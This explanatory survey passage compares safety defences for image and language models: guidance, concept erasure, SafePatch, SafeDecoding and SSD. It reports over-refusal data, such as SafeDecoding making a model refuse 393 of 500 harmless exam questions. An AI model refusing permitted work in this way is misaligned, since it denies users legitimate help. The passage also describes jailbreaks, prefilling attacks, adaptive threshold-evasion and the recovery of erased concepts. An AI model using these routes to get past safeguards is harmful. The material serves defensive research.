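The score is high if the user's prompt takes the image far from where it would go unprompted and close to where the negative prompt would take it. Since nothing is divided by $1-p$, the score doesn't become extremely large as $p$ approaches 1. The full estimate averages the evidence from earlier steps and adds a look-ahead term, weighted by $k$, for the network's current prediction of the finished image. Weakening the look-ahead by lowering $k$ from 16 to 2, with the threshold scaled to match, raised the attack success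 rate on the P4D prompts from 2.6 to 12.6 percent.

If the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the sampler leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score down to $\tau$, which means subtracting $\omega(\epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing)$ with

$$\omega = \frac{\text{score} - \tau}{k\,\lVert \epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2}$$

Suppose each prediction has only two numbers, $k$ is 2 and there are no earlier steps. The unprompted prediction is (0, 0), the negative prompt gives (1, 0) and the user's prompt gives (0.9, 0.3). The score is $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$. With a threshold of 0.2, $\omega$ is 0.3 and the prediction becomes (0.6, 0.3), which has a score of 0.2. The second number, which is unrelated to the concept, stays the same. This is a projection, because the prediction moves to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. A harmless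 prompt that gives (0, 1) has a score of −1, so the sampler doesn't change its prediction.

The method in the experiments is stronger than this derivation justifies, because Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega$ by 1.8, which overshoots the threshold. Lowering the multiplier to 1.4 raised the attack success rate from 2.6 to 14.1 percent on P4D and from 16.4 to 41.7 percent on MMA-Diffusion. The projection explains the direction and the on-off behavior, but much of the protection comes from a multiplier chosen by experiment.

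### Results on nudity, violence and style

In their main test, Choi and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on published adversarial prompts designed to produce nudity, and used the NudeNet classifier to check the images for it. The Ring-A-Bell prompts come in three versions, numbered 16, 38 and 77. The researchers calculated CLIPScore and FID on images generated from 1,000 everyday captions in the COCO collection. FID here measures how far those images are from the unprotected model's images.

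The comparison includes five concept erasure methods: ESD, CA, MACE, UCE and RECE. SAFREE filters the encoding of the prompt, and TraSCE steers the image with gradients. The attack columns show success rates in percent.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell 16 | Ring-A-Bell 38 | Ring-A-Bell 77 | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.6 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | 31.10 | – |
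| ESD | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 31.39 | 53.39 |
| CA | 60.0 | 68.4 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 41.5 | 56.8 | 31.60 | 56.19 |
| MACE | 13.7 | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 29.15 | 67.49 |
| UCE | 15.8 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 12.0 | 36.4 | 30.14 | 63.30 |
| RECE | 8.4 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 37.7 | 15.5 | 69.5 | 30.87 | 58.40 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 95.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 94.5 | 30.83 | 57.09 |
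| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 92.6 | 92.6 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 58.5 | 91.3 | 30.11 | 58.49 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, max | 78.9 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | 50.5 | 52.6 | 36.8 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 61.1 | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| TraSCE | 16.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 30.67 | 57.11 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 32.6 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 31.7 | 58.4 | 29.53 | 65.37 |
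| Fixed negative prompt | 21.1 | 21.1 | 16.8 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 30.85 | 36.05 |

The new method has the lowest attack success rate on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where MACE and Dynamic Negative Guidance do slightly better. It also changes harmless images least, though it still changes them (FID of 36). The medium preset of Safe Latent Diffusion has both faults of badly set guidance, since it stops almost no attacks and still alters harmless images.

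In Choi and colleagues' test, a plain negative prompt beats all three Safe Latent Diffusion presets. Yu and Moon found the reverse on Ring-A-Bell, where 72.7 percent of images were unsafe with a negative prompt and 33.8 percent with the max preset. The wording of the negative prompt probably explains much of the difference. Choi and colleagues used seven terms, all about nudity, while Yu and Moon tested protection against several kinds of harm at once. The two studies also used different judges.

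How Concept Removal Guidance compares with Dynamic Negative Guidance depends on the latter's settings. At a higher temperature than the one in the table, Choi and colleagues' version of Dynamic Negative Guidance let through 12.6 percent on P4D, 7.0 percent on UnlearnAtk and 7.9 percent on MMA-Diffusion, with an FID of 57.25. Its rate is close to Concept Removal Guidance's on UnlearnAtk and lower on MMA-Diffusion. The clearer advantage of Concept Removal Guidance on this model is that it disturbs harmless images less.

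That advantage mostly disappears on newer models. On SDXL, the new method cut the attack success rate from 74.8 to 6.0 percent on P4D, from 49.3 to 7.7 percent on UnlearnAtk and from 44.0 to 1.6 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Its FID was 44.77, against 44.81 for a fixed negative prompt, and CLIPScore fell from 32.13 to 32.07. On Stable Diffusion 3, the three rates fell from 67.5 to 6.0, from 54.2 to 8.5 and from 48.6 to 2.4 percent. FID was 35.46, against 35.83 for the fixed prompt, and CLIPScore fell from 31.90 to 31.78. The fixed prompt let through 20.5 percent of P4D attacks on SDXL and 13.9 percent on Stable Diffusion 3, so the new method still blocks clearly more of these attacks with about the same loss of quality.

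Violent content is harder to prevent. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" and judged the images with the Q16 classifier instead. Without protection, 96–99 percent of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded. A fixed negative prompt reduced the success rate to 63–76 percent, Dynamic Negative Guidance to 35–40 percent, and Concept Removal Guidance to 25–30 percent.

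The quality scores for violence also miss a likely drawback, which is that guidance can suppress images the policy permits. A policy that bans gore but permits a picture of a 1916 field hospital depends on context, and this guidance uses only a list of words. The history teacher wants a picture of wounded soldiers, but the negative prompt steers the model away from them. Everyday COCO captions rarely test that conflict.

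For painting styles, the measured effect of guidance depends on whether a model or people judge the images. GPT-4o recognized Van Gogh's style in 80 percent of the unprotected images and 10 percent of the guided ones, and its accuracy on four other painters fell from 90 to 78 percent. Thirty human participants recognized Van Gogh in 25.9 percent of the guided images, but saw no loss in the other styles.

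### Conditions behind the 2.6 percent

Choi and colleagues selected their seven negative terms by checking which candidates scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of their test sets. When they repeated the test with eight words suggested by Grok, a language model, the success rate rose to 5.3 percent on P4D and 27.1 percent on MMA-Diffusion, and fell slightly to 4.9 percent on UnlearnAtk. These are probably fairer estimates of what an operator would get, though the other settings still come from experiments on the same prompt sets.

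All the prompt sets predate the method, so none of the prompts exploits its score or threshold. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may get through. An attacker who can query the service repeatedly could look for wording that keeps concept presence just under the threshold, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that would work.

The operator must also name each concept in advance. With guidance against nudity only, 87 to 91 percent of the violence attacks still succeeded. Guiding against both lowered the success rate of the violence attacks to between 22 and 26 percent and kept that of P4D at 4.6 percent, but FID rose to 43.15. Time per image went from 3.2 seconds without protection to 4.8 with one concept and 6.4 with two. If each further concept adds as much, each image would take about 19 seconds under a policy with ten categories. Putting one long list in a single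 negative prompt avoids the extra time, but Yu and Moon's results suggest that broad lists protect poorly.

*Decoupled Safety Control*, from October 2026, addresses a related weakness in many methods, which use one fixed description of unsafe content to detect a problem, choose the correction and decide how long to apply it. This approach works badly when harmful and harmless features overlap. The new method makes these decisions separately at each step, and can suppress the content, correct it more cautiously or stop adding corrections. Combined with Safe Latent Diffusion, it cut the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 88.1 to 16.9 percent. The operator must still specify the unsafe concepts.

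Guidance works only where the operator controls the sampler, as in a hosted service. Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer can leave guidance out as easily as they can remove Stable Diffusion's bundled image filter. Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art generated pictures that this filter would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

### Models with only a few steps

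Many newer models need far fewer steps than the 50 in these tests. Choi and Yoon (2026) explain in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that this is a problem for guidance because most methods make a small correction at each step and rely on the total. Reaching the same total in 4 steps instead of 50 requires corrections 12.5 times as large. A correction that large can move the image outside the range the network has learned to handle, and few steps remain to correct the error. In a long run, a method can also protect image quality by limiting guidance to an early stage, but in a very short run it must act at nearly every step.

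Guo and Du's VSF makes models with one to eight steps less dependent on accumulated corrections. In the attention layers, it flips the sign of the values that come from the negative prompt, which subtracts the concept as the network forms its prediction.

Choi and Yoon's method, VESFlow, edits the direction $v$ itself. It estimates the finished image from the current one, has a classifier $g$ score the chance that this estimate is unsafe, and adds

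$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g}{1-g}$$

multiplied by a strength setting. This is the exact guidance formula with a single estimate in place of the average over possible finished images. The first factor is 3 at $t = 0.75$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and one third at $t = 0.25$, and it grows without limit near $t = 1$, so Choi and Yoon cap it. The correction is therefore largest at the start, when the estimate of the finished image is poorest. Leaving out the first step is still worse: on an eight-step model, the success rate on Ring-A-Bell rose from 26.6 to 58.2 percent.

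The VESFlow paper compares its method with others on an eight-step version of FLUX and a four-step model derived from FLUX, called MeanFlow here. The competing guidance methods were tuned for short runs. The table gives attack success rates in percent and includes DVE, which steers toward a harmless substitute concept.

| Method | FLUX: Ring-A-Bell nudity | FLUX: MMA-Diffusion nudity | FLUX: Ring-A-Bell violence | MeanFlow: Ring-A-Bell nudity | MeanFlow: MMA-Diffusion nudity | MeanFlow: Ring-A-Bell violence |
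|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.6 | 66.5 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 41.7 | 80.8 |
| ESD (weights changed) | 59.5 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 65.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 67.1 | 40.3 | 76.0 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2 | 63.2 | 88.4 | 65.8 | 33.0 | 76.0 |
| DVE | 29.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 68.8 |
| VESFlow | 26.6 | 5.2 | 42.8 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 49.6 |

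Safe Text Embedding Guidance barely reduced nudity because its classifier often missed it in the estimated image, so the method skipped the correction. DVE worked with eight steps but much less well with four. It kept violence low on FLUX, but the images strayed from the prompt's meaning. VESFlow prevented nudity best on both models, but with four steps about half of the violent prompts still produced violent images.

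FID and CLIPScore hardly changed under VESFlow, partly because a filter compares each prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the guidance if they aren't similar enough. A harmless prompt therefore takes 0.96 seconds, compared with 2.16 seconds when the guidance runs. An adversarial prompt that isn't similar enough to the listed words would also get no guidance, so Choi and Yoon set the filter's threshold conservatively to reduce that risk. They tested only nudity and violence on models from the FLUX family. Each new concept needs a classifier that can recognize it.

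## Can prohibited content be trained out of an image model?

Concept erasure can make prohibited content rare when people use ordinary prompts, but most tested methods leave much of the information needed to generate it in the model's weights. Methods that remove more of that information also tend to make the model worse at generating permitted content.

Retraining an image model without the prohibited content takes a lot of compute and doesn't fully stop the model from producing it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. They tested the original and retrained models on I2P, 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce unsafe images. The original model (version 1.4) produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the retrained one (version 2.0) still produced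 417. Erasing a concept from a finished model takes far less compute.

### Fine-tuning toward a guided target

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a model to behave as if a negative prompt were always on. It lowers the probability of each image $x$ according to how strongly the original model associates that image with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

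Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the network's noise prediction. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the training loss as the squared distance from that target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_c^{\text{new}} - \big(\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

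Here $\epsilon_c^{\text{new}}$ is the new model's prediction when the prompt names the concept, and $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the original model's predictions with and without that prompt. Suppose that for one number in the image, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". At $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so the new model learns to lower the prediction by 0.3 in response to the word instead of raising it by 0.3. The method needs no training pictures because the model generates its own half-finished images and a frozen copy of the original supplies both predictions. Training stops after 1,000 updates.

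The effect of the training depends on which weights it changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, so it suppresses Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and mostly spares other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers, which can draw a concept that the prompt never mentions. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity, because many prompts lead to nude images without asking for them.

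Training prohibited content out of a model doesn't slow image generation, because the network performs the same calculations with different weights. In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) report unchanged speed for their method, which fine-tunes the model with rewards for safe images that still fit their descriptions. Concept Removal Guidance, by comparison, makes each image take longer to generate.

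### Calculating new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip the training. In a cross-attention layer, one matrix turns the encoding of each word into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Their method, UCE, replaces each matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the $W$ that minimizes

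$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ contains the concepts to erase and $P$ the ones to preserve. The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

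The edit takes less than a minute and can erase many artists at once, but there is a limit. With 100 artists erased, CLIPScore fell from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 erased, CLIPScore was 21.06 and FID was 72.40, so the model was badly damaged. A single matrix has to satisfy all the constraints, and they conflict when there are too many.

Editing only the prohibited word is also insufficient, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still produced a picture of a puppy. MACE therefore first recalculates the matrices so that the surrounding words act as if the prompt had named something generic, such as "sky" instead of "airplane". It then trains a small add-on for each concept that weakens the word's influence on the part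 of the picture where the object would appear. Finally, it merges up to 100 of these add-ons into the model's weights.

MACE trains mostly on the later sampling steps. When a model generates a portrait of Paul Walker, the early steps determine only that the image will contain a face, so changing them could degrade portraits of other people named Paul. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), this dependence on diffusion steps makes MACE unusable for autoregressive image models, whereas UCE works with any model that has linear cross-attention layers.

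### Retraining the text encoder

A developer can also retrain the text encoder, without changing the image network, so that the encoding of an unsafe prompt moves toward that of a safe one. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare several versions of this method in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe prompt with a separately generated safe counterpart, while SafeR-CLIP pairs it with a safe prompt whose encoding is already close. DES moves the encodings of unsafe prompts toward that of a distant safe prompt and removes the direction that corresponds to nudity.

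AdvUnlearn adds adversarial training, in which the developer searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the method, found that retraining the text encoder resisted attacks better than retraining the image network. Developers can also use the same retrained encoder in other diffusion models.

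### Removed or only out of reach?

Erasure methods can remove a single object or style almost completely on ordinary prompts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a classifier recognized the erased concept in at most 4.4 percent of the images. Broad categories are harder to remove. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the erasure method ESD lowered the share of unsafe images across the seven categories of the I2P benchmark only from 27 to 20 percent.

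Researchers have often recovered erased concepts. The ESD paper stated in 2023 that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later tests contradict this. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish between avoidance, where the model is steered away from a concept it can still draw, and removal, where it has become unlikely to draw the concept at all. To tell the two apart, they used an automated search for inputs that bring the concept back. In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 sampling steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture.

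The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognized the concept. The last column shows its accuracy on concepts that nobody tried to erase, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing a started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
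| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

On ordinary prompts, UCE and ESD-x seem to erase a concept almost as well as gradient ascent does. But a suitable input brings the concept back about two thirds of the time, so these methods mostly just stop ordinary prompts from producing it. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it but also does the most damage to unrelated concepts.

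The unfinished pictures already contain traces of the concept, so a high score on them doesn't come entirely from what the erased model retained. But gradient ascent scored only 3.2 percent from the same kind of start, so the models with high scores must have supplied much of the concept themselves. Even gradient ascent didn't remove everything. In some cases, adding random noise during sampling brought back a concept that the input search had failed to recover. The study doesn't cover nudity, which is harder to define than a dog or a painter's style.

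Han and Li found a similar weakness for nudity in models that accept a picture as well as a prompt. When given a nude image and asked for a naked person, ESD, SafeGen, RECE, MACE and Co-Erasing returned a safe image in only 8 to 29 percent of cases. ForceForget did so in 96.4 percent.

### One starting noise or twenty

Erased content can also return without an attack. Many tests use only one fixed starting noise per prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, September 2026) tested 200 nudity prompts with one starting noise each and then with 20.

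The average failure rate hardly changed with more starting noises. ESD produced nudity in 14.0 percent of images with one noise and 12.75 percent with 20. But prompts that had passed the first test still produced nudity with new starting noises, in 7 percent of images for ESD, 22 percent for MACE and 25 percent for UCE. The paper's highest figure, 55 percent, is for Forget-Me-Not, which barely erases nudity, since it failed on 152 of the 200 prompts with a single noise.

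A 7 percent failure rate is high when users can generate again. If every passing prompt had a 7 percent chance of producing a nude image on each try, about 77 percent of them would produce at least one in 20 tries ($1 - 0.93^{20}$). The real share is probably lower, because failures concentrate on certain prompts.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the failures of erasure methods to how they sample noise during training. Only some starting noises lead to the concept, so uniform sampling uses many of the limited updates on noises that are already harmless. They instead use a classifier to score 20 candidate noises and train on the four that show the concept most strongly. This cut ESD's failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 images, and those of ACE, another fine-tuning method, from 491 to 60. They evaluated the results with a different classifier, so the improvement doesn't come only from fooling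 the one used in training. Any finite sample could still miss rare noises that trigger the concept.

### What the usual quality scores miss

Many erasure papers report little loss of quality, based on FID and CLIPScore. In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues repeated the comparison with TIFA, a test based on detailed questions about each picture, using about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. They also used GenEval, which tests whether a model draws the right objects, colors and counts.

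All the methods in the table aim to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity. Attack success is a percentage averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P. SAGE is Yousaf and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Attack success | CLIPScore | FID | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.6 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| DES | 1.0 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
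| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| MACE | 7.4 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES is the clearest case of a hidden loss. Its FID is better than the unprotected model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score falls from 76.3 to 71.6. On questions about food, which have nothing to do with nudity, the score falls from 84.1 to 71.1. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score drops much further, to 63.1, and its accuracy on counting questions falls from 63.6 to 44.5. But AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIPScore also get worse, so its loss is less hidden and "illusion" describes DES better.

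Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to a contraction of the encodings. They measure the spread of the encodings $z^{(i)}$ of $B$ harmless prompts as the average squared distance from their mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2$$

DES reduces the spread of prompt encodings to 80 percent of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduces it to 72 percent. As the encodings move closer together, the image network has less information to distinguish "two nurses" from "three nurses". Which encodings are closest to each other also changes, so a prompt about cats can end up among the closest matches for one about dogs.

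The usual safeguard doesn't prevent this because it keeps each harmless prompt close to its own original encoding but ignores the distances between prompts. Suppose the encodings of two prompts are 20 degrees apart and each moves 5 degrees toward the other. Each still has a nearly perfect cosine similarity of 0.996 with its original, but the angle between them has halved and their variance has fallen by three quarters.

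SAGE adds two terms to DES's training loss. One penalizes encodings that are less spread out than the original model's, and the other preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts. Restoring the original similarities could also restore links to nudity, so SAGE shifts the encodings toward "nudity" before comparing them. SAGE scores 75.4 on TIFA, less than a point below the unprotected model, and reduces attack success from 67.6 to 1.2 percent.

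Within DES, the question categories whose encodings contracted most also lost the most accuracy ($r = -0.86$), but this is only a correlation. The experiment with SAGE is stronger evidence that contraction is a cause, because adding the spread term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. Contraction can't explain every loss in the table, though, since MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still has a TIFA score of only 62.6.

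### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept most predictably harms concepts close to it. Amara and colleagues tested this with EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark, and report that erasure degrades concepts that nobody meant to erase. Han and Li saw an example when they asked models with nudity erased for portraits of 110 celebrities. The models treated with MACE and Co-Erasing failed to produce recognizable faces, while the model treated with ForceForget produced recognizable portraits 90.7 percent of the time.

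The choice of substitute concept affects what else changes when a prohibited concept is erased. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that redirecting every prohibited concept to the same generic target, such as an empty prompt, ignores the effect on related concepts. Bui, Vu and colleagues instead choose a suitable substitute for each concept. An empty prompt also contains no information about the scene, so steering toward it can change the pose and background. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, address this by training on pairs of pictures, one with a nude person and one with the same person clothed in the same scene.

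On I2P prompts, their method cut the share of unsafe images from 51 to 2.7 percent, while ESD cut it to 8 percent. Human judges choosing among four methods preferred its images 49.2 percent of the time. However, its score on an automatic measure of structural similarity to the original image was nearly the same as ESD's, at 75.1 against 74.6.

### A correction outside the weights

Meng and colleagues avoid changing the original model at all. They argue that unsafe and harmless concepts share so much of the network that any edit to its weights will damage both. Their SafePatch runs a second, trained network $S_\phi$ beside the frozen model and adds its output to each noise prediction:

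$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_p) + S_\phi(z_t, t, c_p, s)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt and $s$ is a safety instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". The second network starts as a copy of part of the original. It learns from unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures that keep everything else in the scene, and from ordinary pictures so that it adds nothing when the content is harmless.

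SafePatch lowered the share of unsafe images on I2P from 27 to 7 percent. On Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, the share fell from 81 to 6 percent for nudity and from 96 to 24 percent for violence. Unlike erasure, SafePatch needs extra computation at every sampling step, and each base model needs its own trained copy. As with guidance, people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

Meng and colleagues conclude that SafePatch causes no noticeable loss of quality, since FID improved slightly from 25.22 to 24.90 and CLIPScore from 31.28 to 31.46. But DES also improved its FID while losing almost five points on TIFA, so SafePatch could have a similar loss that these scores don't show.

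## How well do decoding constraints keep text within a policy?

Decoding constraints can stop many attacks on small open models, but often with serious drawbacks. Rules about permitted words or formats control only the form of an answer. Methods that reweight the model's next-token probabilities can take meaning into account, but one of the best known made a model refuse 393 of 500 harmless exam questions. Almost all the evidence comes from models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

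### Hard constraints on words and formats

Word lists and grammars are hard constraints, which rule out some tokens completely. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) note in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that widely used software for running language models supports grammars, as do some commercial services. They also found that format constraints can weaken a model's refusals.

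A grammar can guarantee that an answer has a "title" field and a "body" field, but the body can contain any text, and whether that text is harmful depends on what it means in context. Word lists, like negative prompts, handle context poorly. A ban on "blood" would spoil the history teacher's paragraph, yet a gory scene could avoid the word. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, point out that a polite answer without profanity can still give detailed instructions for a crime. Conversely, the moderation classifier they used gives a high harm score to a refusal that repeats the harmful request.

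Hard constraints work best when a developer can read every possible output in advance. For example, a bank's chatbot that can only choose among 40 approved replies will never give instructions for making a weapon, but it also can't write a new reply.

Formats can lower the quality of permitted answers, partly because masking distorts the model's probabilities. A format that puts the conclusion before the reasons may also make the model answer before it has worked through the problem.

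### Multiplying by a second opinion

Soft reweighting leaves every token possible but changes the odds. The basic formula multiplies the model's probability for the next token $x_n$ by a classifier's score:

$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, a) \propto P(x_n \mid x_{<n})\; P(a \mid x_{\le n})^{\omega}$$

Here $a$ is the desired property, such as compliance with the policy, and $\omega$ sets the strength. Suppose a model has written "The surgeon picked up the saw and", and the next word is "cut" with a probability of 60 percent or "paused" with 40 percent. A classifier estimates that the text has a 20 percent chance of complying with the policy after "cut" and a 90 percent chance after "paused". At $\omega = 1$, multiplying the probabilities for each word gives 0.12 and 0.36, which become 25 and 75 percent after rescaling. With a perfect classifier, this weighting would be the exact guide described earlier.

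Four early methods obtained the second score in different ways:

- PPLM (2019) approximates the formula indirectly. Before each token, it uses the gradient of a classifier to shift the model's internal activations, which requires extra passes through the network.
- GeDi (2020) uses a small language model that can write in either a desired or an undesired style. Comparing its two sets of probabilities gives a score for every possible next token at once.
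- FUDGE (2021) trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property.
- DExperts (2021) replaces the classifier with two small language models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text.

The DExperts formula is

$$P(x_n) \propto P_M(x_n)\left(\frac{P_{+}(x_n)}{P_{-}(x_n)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P_M$ is the main model's probability, $P_+$ the expert's and $P_-$ the anti-expert's. A token becomes more likely if the expert favors it more than the anti-expert does. As Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) note in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, work of this kind mostly aimed at less toxic or more positive text. Jailbreaks are a harder test.

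### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding, published in 2024, adapted the expert idea to jailbreaks. It has four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to be safer. This copy is the expert.
2. At each position, the decoder compares the $k$ most likely tokens of the two models and raises $k$ until the lists share at least $c$ tokens. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
3. The decoder gives each candidate $x$ the score $P_M(x) + \alpha\,(P_E(x) - P_M(x))$, where $P_E$ is the expert's probability, and turns the scores into a new distribution.
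4. After the first few tokens, the original model continues alone.

A mixing weight $\alpha$ of 0 reproduces the original model's probabilities, a weight of 1 reproduces the expert's, and a higher weight goes beyond the expert's. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives $\alpha = 3$ and $c = 5$ as the official settings and steers only two tokens. Suppose that for a harmful request the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 60 percent and "I" (as in "I cannot") 20 percent, while the expert gives them 5 and 85 percent. "Sure" then scores $0.60 - 1.65 = -1.05$ and "I" scores $0.20 + 1.95 = 2.15$, so the answer starts with "I". For most harmless requests, the two models should agree, so the scores should barely change.

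SafeDecoding constrains only the first few tokens of a response, which largely determine whether a model refuses. Stopping there saves computation and protects quality. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SafeDecoding slowed generation by only 2 to 7 percent per token. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, it cut the success rate of automatically optimized jailbreak prompts from 86 to 0 percent, and of jailbreak prompts rewritten by another language model from 80 to 4 percent.

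But the expert also pushes the model to refuse harmless requests. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on 500 exam questions from MMLU. The model refused one question without protection and 393 with SafeDecoding. They identified refusals by keywords, which can overcount them. On XSTest's harmless but sensitive prompts, Wang and colleagues found that false refusals rose from 27 to 66 percent when they counted keywords, but only from 20 to 28 percent when a language model judged the answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SafeDecoding protected Llama-2-7B well but let many attacks through on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

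SafeDecoding steers only the opening of a response, so it does little to stop a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. When the attacker supplied 10 tokens, the attack succeeded 33 percent of the time on unprotected Llama-2-7B and 34 percent of the time with SafeDecoding.

### Switching schemes when two models disagree

Wang and colleagues' own method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), steers the large model throughout the answer. Its expert is a small model that they trained to break off a harmful answer even after it has begun. The expert also saves time through speculative sampling, drafting three tokens at a time for the large model to check in one pass.

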